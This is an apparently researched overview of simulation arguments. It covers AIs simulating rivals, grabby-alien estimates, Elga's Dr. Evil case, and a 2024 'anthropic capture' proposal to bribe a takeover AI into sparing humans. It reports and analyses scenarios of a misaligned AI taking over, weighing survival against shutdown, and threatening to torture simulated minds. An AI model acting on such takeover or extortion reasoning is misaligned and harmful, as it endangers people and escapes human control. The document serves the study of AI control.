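4. These simulations use a tiny part of the AI's resources, so it runs a vast number of them.
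5. The simulated people are conscious, and they outnumber all other observers in our situation.

The essay concludes that we are probably in one of these simulations. Its argument is a series of plausible steps, without a model or calculation, and it lists eight ways the thesis could be false. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, replied that he had posted much the same idea and didn't take it very seriously. He called it "a big pile of speculation" and said he distrusts reasoning from one's own existence.

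The idea is older than the 2025 essay. In 2019, *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* described "Fermi simulations", which a civilisation runs to find out how common aliens are and why it sees none. The paper traces Fermi simulations to the philosopher Barry Dainton in 2002. It also described "singularity simulations", which replay the creation of the first superintelligence to learn how it might turn out. Comments under the essay point to a talk, apparently by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, that makes a similar claim.

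As one commenter notes, an AI that shared its makers' values would want the same information before it expanded, so the simulator doesn't have to be a paperclip maximizer.

### Would it expect to meet anyone?

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, by Tristan Cook, estimates how common expanding civilisations are. A "grabby" civilisation expands at a substantial fraction of the speed of light and visibly changes the space it takes over. Cook starts with wide uncertainty about how hard it is for intelligent life to evolve, how many planets can support it and how many civilisations expand. He then takes into account that we appeared 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, on a planet about 4.5 billion years old, and that we see no grabby civilisations.

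The result depends mostly on how we reason from our own existence. SIA favours worlds with many observers in our position, and therefore worlds where intelligent life evolves easily. But grabby civilisations can't be too common, or one would already have taken over the Earth. SSA doesn't favour a world just because it contains more people like us. Cook applies it to a reference class of people in civilisations that have not yet expanded, and asks how typical we are among them.

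| Starting assumption about intelligent life | Chance that we are alone in the observable universe, SIA | Chance that we are alone, SSA |
|---|---|---|
| Evolves fairly easily | below 0.1% | 64% |
| Middle estimate | below 0.1% | 85% |
| Rarely evolves | below 0.1% | 92% |

Cook's SIA result agrees with Finnveden's earlier finding that SIA implies other expanding civilisations in our future. Finnveden also showed that people who want to maximise total good, and who choose for all their copies, should act as if such civilisations exist even if they reject SIA.

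The SSA figures depend on whether planets around red dwarfs can support advanced life, which is still unknown. Red dwarfs are small, dim stars that can last about 2,000 times as long as the Sun. If their planets can support advanced life, most civilisations should appear far in the future, and ours is strangely early. Grabby civilisations would explain this, because they would fill up space and prevent later civilisations from appearing. Someone certain that these planets are habitable should therefore expect grabby civilisations even under SSA.

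An AI from a planet like ours would start with much the same evidence. It would be nearly certain that it had rivals if it used SIA, and would put the chance at roughly 10% to 35% if it used SSA. That seems enough to justify a precaution that takes few resources. Cook uses Bostrom's estimate that the resources of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, could simulate 10^29 human lives per second. If fewer than 10^12 people live before a civilisation expands, simulating that many would take 10^-17 of those resources for one second.

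The AI might also have no better source of information about rivals for a long time, because telescopes can't detect a rival until its light arrives. In the world that makes our evidence most likely, about 7,000 grabby civilisations appear in a volume the size of the observable universe, but the median wait before we could see one is 1.5 billion years.

These estimates rely on our empty sky as evidence, which is justified only if we are not simulated, because a simulator could have left the aliens out. As in Thomas's argument, we have to ask what an unsimulated civilisation should expect, without assuming that the simulators' sky resembles ours.

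Even an AI that didn't expect to meet anyone might want to know what other superintelligences value. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* suggests that it could use this information for acausal trade with agents it can never contact.

### Could it predict its rivals without simulating them?

Some of what the AI wants to know may not depend on its rivals' goals. Agents with very different goals tend to want the same means, such as matter and energy, and physics limits what any weapon can do, so an AI could learn a lot about how rivals would expand and defend themselves by studying its own options. The essay concedes that game theory might make all superintelligences predictable to one another. But trade requires knowing what the other side wants, and two AIs that fight the same way could want entirely different things.

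It is less clear that simulating the builders of a superintelligence would reveal how it would behave. According to *Our Reality*, simulating the superintelligence itself could be dangerous because it might find a way to influence the outside world. The simulating AI would therefore stop before the superintelligence was built and infer its behaviour from the people about to build it. A commenter compares this to studying the single-celled ancestors of humans to learn about human psychology, because a superintelligence would keep changing long after the simulation ended.

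The method is useful only if the AI can't predict from a species' biology what the species will build, but can predict from a nearly finished design what that design will become. This could be true, because which company or government builds a superintelligence first may depend on accidents that nobody can calculate in advance, while the goals of a finished system may be plain to anyone who can inspect it. But if those accidents make little difference, the AI could estimate the range of rivals directly, as the essay concedes. And if superintelligences keep revising their goals for thousands of years, a simulated history that stops at their creation won't show what they eventually want.

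Another commenter doubts that humans could invent a superintelligence the simulators hadn't already thought of. He finds it more plausible that a civilisation would simulate others to see how they approach unsolved problems in philosophy, in case its own approach has a blind spot. That would also be a reason to simulate many different histories, but it doesn't explain why the simulations should stop when superintelligence arrives.

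### Would the simulated people be conscious?

Engineers simulate cars and aircraft without following every molecule, and one of the essay's critics expects an AI to take similar shortcuts. To learn how often each kind of superintelligence appears, the AI doesn't need to know what any particular person decides. A statistical model of governments, economies and research groups might supply those frequencies without simulating anyone's brain. The AI could then use the computing power it saved to sample many more histories. Harris raised a similar objection to simulations for strategic intelligence. The objection is especially strong against an AI that wants to save every possible resource for its main goal.

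A commenter who finds the essay persuasive suggests fully simulating only the people directly involved in building AI, with rough stand-ins for everyone else. If that is 1,000 people instead of the 100 billion in a whole history, and each takes the same computation, a run needs 100 million times less computation and contains 100 million times fewer conscious people. An AI that used a fixed amount of computing power would therefore create as many observers as before, spread over more histories, but one that wanted a fixed number of histories would create far fewer observers.

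The AI would still have to check its rough models of civilisations. If it had never observed another civilisation, it could compare these models only with its own makers' history and with detailed simulations. It might therefore run some simulations with conscious people in them, even if nearly all its simulations had none. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* points out that if most simulations contain nobody conscious, your own consciousness is evidence that you are not in one.

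### Is it suspicious to live just before superintelligence?

*Our Reality* also argues from our place in history. If the arrival of superintelligence is the most important event there will ever be, it seems strange that we live so close to it. But if AIs simulated the years before it again and again, our position would be unsurprising, because most conscious people would live in those years.

For someone who already believes that these simulations exist, the date can affect how likely it is that they are in one. Suppose one original history contains 100 billion people before superintelligence arrives, 10 billion of whom live in the last few decades, and an AI runs 1,000 simulations of those decades alone. Then 99% of all these people are simulated, compared with 99.9% of those who live in those decades.

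The date may also be evidence that such simulations exist, depending on whom we count. About 8% of the people ever born are alive today. If everyone in the simulations lives at our stage of history, finding ourselves here favours the simulations by a factor of about 12. Also counting the enormous numbers of people who might live after superintelligence makes the factor far larger, but this relies on the same disputed reasoning as the doomsday argument. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* recommends counting only people who could wonder whether they are simulated, which excludes seventeenth-century peasants, for example. Most people who have met that condition so far are alive today, so the factor falls to nearly one.

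An efficient simulator would also concentrate on rerunning the moments when a small accident could change which superintelligence appeared. A commenter compares this to a program that tests a poker strategy. After playing a few hands from each starting deal, the program stops replaying deals where the player always folds and concentrates on those that could go either way. If an AI sampled histories like this, people in its simulations would see important events depend on coincidence more often than unimportant ones. This prediction is hard to check because we remember close calls in important events and forget the others.

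Much of the essay's other evidence would be unsurprising even if there were no simulators. Cook's model, for example, explains why we see no aliens, since a grabby civilisation would have prevented us from evolving. The essay treats the universe's complexity as a sign of an accurate simulation and its simple laws as a sign of an efficient one, but acknowledges that these two points are in tension.

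According to the essay, our simulation will end or restart once we lose control to a superintelligence or make sure we never build one. Nobody inside the simulation could record that this had happened. But if the world carried on for centuries after we lost control to a superintelligence, that would be evidence against the thesis.

A simulation should still be useful to the AI even if the people in it wonder whether they are simulated. Bostrom notes that original civilisations would come up with the same arguments, so simulated people who discuss them are behaving just as original people would.

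### Are influential people more likely to be simulated?

Bostrom suggests that if someone finds their own fame too improbable to put down to chance, it might be evidence that they are simulated. He describes this as a reason beyond the general argument, which applies to everyone.

Carlsmith thinks that being someone simulators would simulate more often adds very little to the probability that you are simulated. He compares Donald Trump with a janitor in Des Moines and supposes that each is 60% confident that something prevents large numbers of simulations. If nothing does, simulators run our whole history many times and also make many extra simulations of Trump. With 1,000 whole histories and a million extra simulations of Trump, the janitor's credence that he is simulated should be 39.96%, and Trump's should be 39.99996%. The difference is tiny because the whole histories alone are enough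 to assign almost all of the remaining 40% to being simulated.

The objection works because simulations of whole histories include the janitor. If the simulators made only partial simulations, with conscious leaders and unconscious janitors, a conscious janitor could conclude that he was original, while Trump's credence would stay at about 40%. An AI that wanted to save computation might well make partial simulations, so under the argument from rivals, the probability that you are simulated could depend heavily on who you are.

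People whose decisions shape superintelligence would then have the most reason to suspect they are simulated. *Our Reality* nevertheless argues that Sam Altman and Elon Musk should put less credence in its thesis, because exciting roles like theirs suggest a simulation made for entertainment. This advice seems hasty, because an AI studying how superintelligence arises would also need to simulate them carefully.

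Most other people should be slow to apply this reasoning to themselves. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* warns that people overestimate how special they and their group are, and recommends relying on independent measures such as extreme wealth. It estimates that about 1,000 people work on preventing global catastrophes, but adds that many people who think about simulations belong to that group. Belonging to it is surprising only if the people who think about simulations far outnumber it. The essay also treats its readers' interest in superintelligence as evidence, but people who read long forum posts about superintelligence would be interested in it whether or not they were simulated.

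### What this does to the trilemma

A superintelligent AI might simulate civilisations like ours to learn about its rivals. This information would be useful for almost any goal, and an AI indifferent to suffering would have no moral reason to abstain. This motive counts against Bostrom's second proposition, that the fraction of mature civilisations interested in running such simulations (f_I) is close to zero. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* suggests that if all benevolent AIs refused to run them, the probability that we are simulated might fall only from 99.999% to 99.9%.

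The first proposition also becomes harder to establish. As the Center on Long-Term Risk notes, an AI that destroys its makers may go on to expand through space itself. If it does, that civilisation counts as mature for the purpose of counting simulators, so the extinction of its makers does not lower f_P, the fraction of civilisations that mature.

Simulations of other species are not ancestor simulations in Bostrom's sense, but Cook shows that including them need not change the number of simulated people like us. If each grabby civilisation runs the same number of simulations, and the sampled histories are representative of real ones, then the same histories get simulated by different civilisations. There will be as many simulated people like us as if each civilisation had simulated its own past. We can therefore take N_I to be the number of sampled histories that contain conscious people.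 An AI that guessed badly about which species exist might simulate people like us far more or less often than this.

An AI would learn less from each extra history than from the one before, so N_I need not be astronomically large. By the usual statistical standard, estimating the share of rivals with a certain goal to within one percentage point takes about 10,000 examples. In Cook's most likely world, about 2.5% of civilisations at our stage become grabby, so an AI would have to sample 400,000 histories to find 10,000 of them. The table applies Bostrom's formula with f_P at 2.5%, counting only these simulations and assuming every history has the same number of people.

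| Expanding AIs that run conscious simulations (f_I) | Conscious histories each one runs (N_I) | Fraction of people simulated (f_sim) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 400,000 | 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 400,000 | 91% |
| All | 400 | 91% |
| All | 40 | 50% |

The motive could therefore make f_I close to one without making f_sim close to one. If every expanding AI used unconscious models for 99.99% of its 400,000 histories and ran only the other 40 in full to check the models, people like us would be as likely to be original as simulated.

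## Can one agent sway another by creating simulated copies of it?

An agent could simulate its rivals to study them, but it could also create simulated minds to change what someone else does, by making that person unsure whether they are simulated. *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Elga, 2004) describes the standard case.

Dr. Evil has a battlestation on the moon that nobody can attack, and he is about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, sends him a message saying that it has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put Dup in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences are always indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, so Dup is reading the same message. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

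The Force can't harm the real Dr. Evil. Elga argues that he should surrender anyway, because he should think he is equally likely to be Dup or Dr. Evil.

### Why Dr. Evil should be unsure who he is

Elga uses the case of O'Leary to answer the objection that Dr. Evil remembers being Dr. Evil. O'Leary spends a night locked in the trunk of his car. He knows he will wake at one o'clock and again at two, and that by two he will have forgotten waking at one. When he wakes at one, he remembers no earlier awakening, but this gives him no reason to think it is one o'clock, because he would remember none at two either.

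Dup likewise remembers growing up as a young evil mastermind. Dr. Evil can trust these memories as a record of what happened to Dr. Evil and still doubt that it happened to him. Elga compares him with someone who knows she has received another person's childhood memories, including one of holding a one-eyed teddy bear. She can be sure that somebody held the bear and that it wasn't her.

So far this shows only that Dr. Evil should be unsure. To show that his credence should be exactly one half, Elga imagines researchers who duplicate a man called Al in his sleep. They also toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, but they make the duplicate however it lands. Al and the duplicate wake in the same state of mind, knowing all this. Elga makes three claims about what Al should then believe:

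1. His credence in heads should be 10%.
2. If he learned that he was Al, it should still be 10%, because the toss had nothing to do with the duplication.
3. If he learned that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails, it should again be 10%.

The second claim implies that being Al with tails is nine times as likely as being Al with heads. The third implies that being the duplicate with tails is also nine times as likely as being Al with heads. The two tails cases are therefore equally likely, and since tails has a probability of 90%, each gets 45%. Being Al with heads is one-ninth as likely as either, so it gets 5%, which leaves 5% for being the duplicate with heads. Al's credence that he is Al should therefore be 50%.

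Elga defends the third claim with another version of the story, in which the researchers let only one of the two men wake and keep the other in a coma. Al wakes if the coin lands heads, and the duplicate wakes if it lands tails. If Al should trust his memories, whoever wakes should conclude that he is Al and that the coin landed heads. But the coin lands tails nine times in ten, so he would usually be wrong. Elga concludes that Al learns nothing about the coin from waking, since somebody would have woken in this state of mind either way.

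Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022) object that this is circular, because Elga's treatment of the coma case relies on a step that only someone who already accepts indifference could justify. The arithmetic supports them, since the third claim holds only if Al is 50% confident that he is Al. If he were 60% confident, his credence in heads in that claim would be 0.06/(0.06 + 0.36), or about 14%, rather than the required 10%. Someone who thinks Al's memories are slight evidence that he is Al therefore has no reason to grant the claim. Still, if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, people who held this view and woke with a credence of 14% in heads would find heads only 10% of the time.

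In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson argues that indifference principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty. Risk involves known probabilities, as with a fair coin. Dr. Evil has no known chance of being Dup, so on this view nothing justifies setting the probability at one half. Weatherson adds that such principles tend to produce incoherent beliefs in paradoxical cases, and he questions Elga's notion of evidence.

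However, the threat can work without the exact figure. If a 10% risk of torture is enough to make Dr. Evil surrender, it doesn't matter whether his credence that he is Dup should be 10%, 50% or something vaguer in between. To ignore the threat, he needs to be nearly certain that he is Dr. Evil. The externalist view of evidence could give him that certainty, since it lets him know things about his surroundings that Dup can't know about his own.

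### What the threat depends on

Elga applies indifference only to people in the same possible world. He illustrates this with a story from the philosopher Hartry Field, in which a maintenance man dusting brains in vats notices that the program feeding them their experiences is labelled as that of a maintenance man dusting brains in vats. The man has reason to worry that he is one of them, because he has found the brains. Someone who merely imagines such brains can reasonably think it very unlikely that he is one. The Force therefore has to convince Dr. Evil that Dup exists, not just that he might.

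The threat also works only if Dr. Evil has no evidence that he is not Dup. If he knew that Dup's lights flickered and his own did not, the threat would fail. He must also believe that the Force will carry out its threat. Torturing Dup achieves nothing once the ten minutes are up, so an ordinary enemy might not bother. Elga avoids this problem by stipulating that the Force is perfectly truthful.

The number of duplicates needed depends on the stakes. Suppose destroying the Earth is worth G to Dr. Evil and being tortured would cost him L. With n duplicates, his credence that he is one of them should be n/(n + 1), and he should surrender if n × L is greater than G. One duplicate is enough if he would give up his plan to avoid torture. If the plan is worth 50 times as much to him as avoiding torture, the Force needs more than 50. (Dr. Evil could respond with duplicates of his own that suffer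 if they surrender, and Elga is uncomfortable with the "brain race" that might follow.)

A selfish Dr. Evil doesn't need an unusual decision theory to reach this result. If he is Dup, surrendering causes him to be treated well, so causal and evidential decision theorists can agree. He can also reach it without considering which man he is, by choosing one policy for himself and all his duplicates and caring equally about each of them. Surrendering then gives up G once and avoids L for each of the n duplicates.

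But if Dr. Evil cares only about destroying the Earth, no number of duplicates will sway him. A duplicate can't affect the Earth whatever he does, and Dr. Evil doesn't mind being tortured. To influence him, the Force would have to offer something that advances his goal.

### Anthropic capture

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom applies a similar idea to AI. An AI that thinks it might be in a simulation may try to behave in ways its simulators will reward. He calls this anthropic capture and discusses it as a possible way to control a powerful AI.

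Unlike Dr. Evil, the AI gets no message from a truthful sender, so it has to work out whether such simulators are likely and what they would reward. Its own developers are unlikely to be the simulators, because people with present technology couldn't build a world convincing enough to fool an AI more capable than they are. A civilisation with the resources of many galaxies might be able to.

A proposal from 2024 explains how such a civilisation could protect people it will never meet. It assumes that some civilisations like ours build a superintelligent AI and keep control of it, while others lose control to an AI that doesn't share their aims. The plan has four steps:

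1. A civilisation that kept control spreads through space and uses a small part of its resources to simulate many societies on the verge of building such an AI.
2. In some simulations an AI takes over, and the simulators watch what it does. To pass, it must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, leave the humans free on Earth, and rewrite its own code so that it can never harm them.
3. An AI that passes receives ten planets in base reality. An AI that fails gets at most a computer to run on.
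4. An AI that takes over in base reality can't tell that it isn't being tested, so it spares the humans too.

The AI must commit itself by rewriting its code before it becomes capable enough to find out whether it is simulated. If it then takes over more and more of the universe, it will grow more confident that it is in base reality, because simulating so much would take enormous resources. But by then it can no longer go back on its commitment.

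### When sparing humans pays

Suppose the AI wants as many paperclips as possible and values every planet equally, as raw material. Sparing humans costs it one planet if it is in base reality and earns it ten if it is in one of these simulations. If p is its credence that it is in one of them, sparing humans pays when:

10 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

This is true when p is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. The AI can therefore think it is probably in base reality and still have reason to spare us.

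The figure of 1/11 assumes that every simulation offers the reward. If the AI also thinks there is a 50% chance that it is in a simulation run for some other purpose, where sparing humans brings no reward and no loss, the threshold falls to 1/22. In general, a simulation that offers the reward has to be more than a tenth as likely as base reality.

The number of simulations needed depends on how often civilisations keep control. The table assumes that half of civilisations lose control to a single AI, and that the simulators give up ten planets each time.

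| Civilisations that keep control | Simulations each of them must run | Planets each of them pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 100 billion | 1 trillion |

An AI that cares only about how many planets it gets would be equally satisfied with a tenth as many simulations if each gave it ten times as many planets. The simulations might not be needed, because the AI and the civilisation could make the same exchange by acausal trade if each could predict the other. The case for running them anyway is that a newly built AI may not reason this way, and may give more weight to a reward it could be about to receive.

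An AI that spares us may lose far more than one planet, because sparing us could slow its expansion into space. The fastest way to expand might be to turn the whole Earth into factories, which would make it uninhabitable. Because the universe is expanding, each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, and rival civilisations might take others. The 2024 proposal estimates that a one-year delay would lose the AI no more than a hundred-millionth of everything it could reach.

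If the simulators offered ten times that amount, they would use a ten-millionth of their resources for each AI they reward. If one civilisation in 100 keeps control, each civilisation that does can run the ten simulations needed with a millionth of its resources. If only one in a million keeps control, each has to give away 1%. If fewer than about one in 100 million do, even all their resources would not be enough.

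An AI that mainly wants to survive should be easier to influence, because one planet is worth little to it. The proposal offers such an AI guaranteed survival if it hands power to a successor that shares human aims, a 50% chance if it only spares the humans, and at most 25% if it harms them. However, the AI might also be able to improve its chances by taking over the universe, simulating its own early life many times, and letting every copy live.

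### Could the AI tell that it is not simulated?

Even if it looked for flaws, an AI at this early stage would struggle to rule out that its world is a good imitation. The simulators would be far more capable than the AI and would control what it senses and perhaps what it thinks. The AI also would not know what physics or computing power exists outside its own world. If computer simulations weren't good enough, the simulators could use real planets, with fake stars in the sky and tiny robots to watch what happens.

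A more serious difficulty is that the simulators don't know which AIs take over elsewhere, so they have to simulate a range of plausible histories. Suppose 1,000 histories really end with an AI taking over, and the simulators run a million simulations, each of a history picked at random from a billion plausible ones. An AI that can't tell which plausible histories are real should be 99.9% confident that it is simulated. But if it could recognise the 1,000 real histories, it would expect only about one of the million simulations to be of a history on that list. If its own history were on the list, the odds that it was simulated would be about 1 to 1,000, and it would have no reason to spare anyone.

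Defenders answer that the AI has the same difficulty as the simulators. It sees a planet with a certain gravity and developers with certain names, but it can't calculate from the laws of physics whether that history ever happened. Those details are as surprising in base reality as in a simulation, so they shouldn't change its credence. This seems right for a newly built AI, which has fewer resources for working out real histories than the simulators do. The simulators could also look for real civilisations about to build an AI in their own part of the universe and watch those histories unfold, so that their sample comes from histories that physics produces.

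The AI could also use the simulators' morals to judge whether it is in a simulation. Decent simulators would not want to make people suffer through a takeover, so they might fill their worlds with unconscious humans or with actors. The AI couldn't easily detect this. But the simulators can't make the AI unconscious too, because a conscious AI would then know that it was not in one of their simulations. And if they refuse to create any AI whose life is constant misery, an AI with such a life can also conclude that it is not in one of their simulations.

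### Simulators who want the opposite

Other simulators might reward AIs for not sparing humans. The table shows the AI's average gain from sparing them if it has a 20% credence that it is in a simulation offering ten planets for doing so, assuming that simulators who want the opposite also offer ten planets. The AI loses that second offer if it spares the humans.

| Credence in simulators who reward the opposite | Credence in base reality | Average gain from sparing humans, in planets |
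|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 70% | 0.3 |
| 15% | 65% | −0.15 |
| 20% | 60% | −0.6 |

If both kinds of simulator are equally likely, their offers cancel out, and the AI does what is best for it in base reality. The opposing side doesn't have to be that likely, because the AI also keeps a planet in base reality by not sparing us. In this example it needs only 13.3%.

Critics suggest that an AI that has taken over the universe could run opposing simulations. It could simulate its younger self so many times that the younger self would almost always be in a simulation where harming humans has no bad consequences. If humans rarely keep control, such AIs would also have far more resources to run simulations than our descendants would.

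The critics' strategy does not work for an AI that only wants paperclips. The winning AI would have turned its planets into paperclips anyway, so promising some of them to a simulated copy adds nothing to the total. The copy's choice makes no difference in such a simulation, and the copy should keep comparing the simulations run by our descendants with base reality. The strategy could work for an AI that cares about what happens to itself, because that AI could gain from a promise of survival.

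It is hard to see who else would give up several planets to have humans killed in a world they can't reach. But some people have said publicly that they would give up resources to have humans spared, and an AI could read their statements. A superintelligent AI might still think of many simulators that we can't, with wishes that conflict in ways we can't predict. It could then ignore them all, or follow the wishes of whichever simulator seemed most likely.

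### Who would pay?

Only a civilisation that kept control of its AI can give these rewards, and doing so does not make it any safer. Each time it rewards a simulated AI, it gives up ten planets to help save one Earth somewhere else. This is a bad trade for someone who values every inhabited planet equally, but a good one for people who already have billions of planets and would rather prevent the deaths of everyone on one Earth than own ten more. The AI also gains, because it values all planets equally.

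They also have to keep their word. People who fear AI now may promise to give up planets, but their descendants will be safe and may have better uses for them. One critic compares the promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Defenders reply that the amount is small enough for a few generous individuals in a rich civilisation to provide. That is plausible if one civilisation in 100 keeps control, but much less so if only one in a million does and each has to give up 1% of its resources.

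Keeping control might also depend very little on luck. A 20% chance that humanity will manage it may reflect our uncertainty about how hard the problem is, rather than the share of civilisations like ours that succeed. Nearly all of them would succeed if the problem is easy, and nearly all would fail if it is hard. One critic estimates that success might be as unlikely as winning 75 coin flips in a row, so that only about one in 4 × 10^22 versions of our history went well. Even if the survivors traded away all their matter, they would then struggle to secure a single star for the others.

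An AI that didn't know how hard the problem was could still have reason to spare humans. Suppose it starts with a 20% credence that the problem is easy and 99% of civilisations keep control, and an 80% credence that almost none do. If each successful civilisation runs one simulation, the AI's credence that it is in one of them should be about 20%, well above 1/11. It would then spare humans even in a world where the problem is hard and nobody will ever reward it. The arrangement would fail if the AI worked out the difficulty before committing itself. Under the proposal, simulators could guard against this by simulating unusually badly organised civilisations, or by tampering with the AI's estimate. An AI that concluded success was almost impossible would then have some reason to distrust that conclusion.

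### Threats and offers

If the Force knew that Dr. Evil never gives in to threats, it would have no reason to create Dup. So he might do best to decide before any message arrives that he will refuse. Elga asks what Dr. Evil should do once he has read the message, when Dup already exists and refusing might get him tortured. Someone who thinks we should follow whatever policy would have been best in advance will say he should still refuse, and an agent who reasons this way is hard to influence by threatening its copies.

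The 2024 proposal is meant to avoid this problem by using an offer instead of a threat. A threat leaves its target worse off than if nobody had tried to influence it. An AI that wants paperclips is better off if simulations exist that can earn it ten extra planets, so a policy of ignoring threats gives it no reason to refuse the offer.

The distinction is less clear for an AI that cares about its own experiences. If it judges its situation by the average over all its copies, adding thousands of simulated copies with a small computer each could leave it worse off than existing once with a universe to itself. It could then reasonably treat the simulations as a threat and ignore them. The same worry applies to the survival version, in which the simulators create an AI that wants to live and then may switch it off. Defenders of this version say the AI still benefits from having existed, but that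 is true only if it values a short life more than none.

Another objection is that if an AI responds to simulators, anyone could exploit it by describing a large enough reward. That would be fair if the AI had to act on a one-in-a-billion chance of an astronomical prize. But the 2024 proposal requires only a moderate reward and a credence of about 9%, so an AI could accept it and still ignore wilder promises. The AI could also dismiss the whole idea, as many shrewd people do.

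Even an AI that accepts the offer might kill many people while taking over. The simulators could reduce its reward for every death, but if it is in base reality and a rival AI takes over first, it loses the universe. A reward of ten planets gives it a reason to avoid pointless killing, but not to accept a much greater risk that a rival takes over first.

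## What happens when agents or coalitions compete to control more minds?

An agent that wants to sway another may need to simulate only a few copies of it. But it might have other reasons to create far more minds, and its rivals might try to create even more. Whether this makes us more likely to be simulated depends on what the minds are for, because many of these purposes don't require minds like ours.

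### Minds as valuable in themselves

Some agents may create minds because they think good lives are worth having. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that digital minds could turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans can, and they call such minds super-beneficiaries. In one example, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Designers could also leave out the boredom that makes repeated pleasures fade, and could make pleasures as intense as the worst human pains.

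These are all reasons to create minds unlike ours. An agent who wants the most well-being should build vast numbers of tiny minds if a mind's capacity for well-being grows more slowly than the resources needed to build it, and a few giant minds if it grows faster. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient. An agent with these values could fill a galaxy with happy minds without creating anyone who lives an ordinary human life and wonders whether they are simulated.

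A forum commentary, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ways for digital minds to outweigh humans. One mind might benefit more from resources than any human could, which wouldn't require many minds, or a population of ordinary minds might outweigh us by being large.

### Minds as votes and bargaining chips

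An agent might also want to control more minds because those minds could vote. If digital minds had political equality, a large enough majority of them would control taxes and property rights. Shulman and Bostrom imagine elections won by whoever can afford the most "voting-clones", exact duplicates who vote as their creator does. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds.

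An agent that wants votes needs minds that share its goals, and the simplest way to get them may be to copy itself. The copies must also know about the election and be able to vote in it. A simulated person who thinks it is 2026 on an original Earth can't vote in the simulators' elections, so wanting votes gives nobody a reason to run ancestor simulations.

Minds that can't vote might still be useful in a negotiation. In *Back to the Future*, Turchin considers an AI that threatens to torture simulated people unless a benevolent AI gives it resources. The threat could work only against an agent that cares about the victims. The victims would have to be conscious, or at least seem so to that agent, but they wouldn't have to live in a world like ours. Turchin thinks the threat is most likely to work when both AIs are in the same physical world.

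### Rescuing people from the past

Turchin's main proposal gives a benevolent AI a reason to copy particular people, including people who died long ago. He wants to relieve suffering that the AI can't reach, either because it is in the past or because it is in another universe. The method has five steps:

1. A person is in unbearable pain.
2. The AI creates 1,000 versions of that person's next moment. Each remembers the pain, but the pain has stopped or greatly eased.
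3. The person now has 1,001 next moments, only one of which continues the original pain. If each is equally likely to be theirs, the chance of relief is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%.
4. Each copy goes on to a happy life, and the AI may later merge some of the copies to save computing power.
5. The AI repeats the process for every further moment in which the original person suffers.

The AI could also make just one copy each time. After ten steps, the person's chance of still being in the original sequence would be 1 in 1,024.

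Turchin assumes that your next moment is any moment that remembers this one, even if nothing physical connects them. He also assumes that you should reason as if your next moment were picked at random from all of these, so your expectations should depend only on how many there are. He thinks a sufferer who is unsure of the philosophy might still give the method a 10% to 50% chance of working.

His first version copied the painful moment itself, so the sufferer could not tell which copy they were. Reviewers objected that this would create new suffering, so he changed the method to start the copies one moment later. An update to the forum version, *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*, mentions a similar correction.

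The AI doesn't know who suffered, so it would have to generate all possible minds at random, which would take enormous resources. Turchin imagines benevolent AIs in many universes sharing this work without communicating, each taking a random part. They would need most of the matter available to them, and he admits that they could use it instead to create many new, much happier people.

Even if everything went to plan, the original person's next painful moment would still happen. The copies would add many happy lives to the world without reducing the pain in it, and someone who wants more happy lives could create them without basing them on anyone from the past. The proposal helps the sufferer only if computers switched on long after the sufferer's death can change what that person should expect to feel next. Anyone who thinks survival requires a causal connection will say that the AI has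 made 1,000 new people who falsely remember being in pain.

Turchin's assumptions also make the proposal testable. If rescuers will do this for everyone, then at each moment of unbearable pain the chance of staying in the original sequence is about 1 in 1,000. Almost no one should experience an hour of such pain without rescue, so anyone who remembers one has strong evidence that either rescuers won't do this for everyone or his assumptions about identity are wrong.

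The rescue would also do little to raise f_sim, because no copy would live through an ordinary day on Earth. Each copy's life would start when the pain stops and continue in something like paradise.

### Defending everyone against one attacker

Turchin expects opposition from evil AIs, which would try to win people back by making even more copies of them in pain. He assumes such AIs are very rare and gives an example in which benevolent AIs have a million times as much computing power.

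Even that advantage might not be enough, because the rescuers have to protect everyone, while an attacker can concentrate on one person. If the benevolent AIs divide their computing power equally among the 100 billion people who have lived, each person's share is a hundred-thousandth of what one evil AI has. If the evil AI then uses all its computing power on one victim, copies of that person in pain outnumber the relieved copies by 100,000 to 1. Turchin agrees that an attack on one randomly chosen person could succeed. He suggests that the benevolent coalition would have an answer but doesn't say what it is.

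He calls this rivalry an acausal war, meaning that the sides affect each other only through what each predicts the other will do. He says a coalition must control as many moments of experience as possible to win. He infers that all AIs have a strong incentive to create simulations, and that any conscious being can therefore be sure it is in one.

### More minds need not mean more minds like ours

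That inference is too strong, because an AI that only wants paperclips gains nothing by changing what dead people should expect, and a coalition that wants to control most minds may have no use for minds like ours.

Suppose rival coalitions create 10^30 minds. The table shows how many of the minds would be like ours, compared with about 10^11 original people.

| Share of created minds that are like ours | Created minds like ours | Number per original person | Fraction of people like us who are simulated |
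|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10^15 | 10^15 | 10,000 | 99.99% |
| 1 in 10^19 | 10^11 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 10^25 | 100,000 | 1 in a million | 0.0001% |

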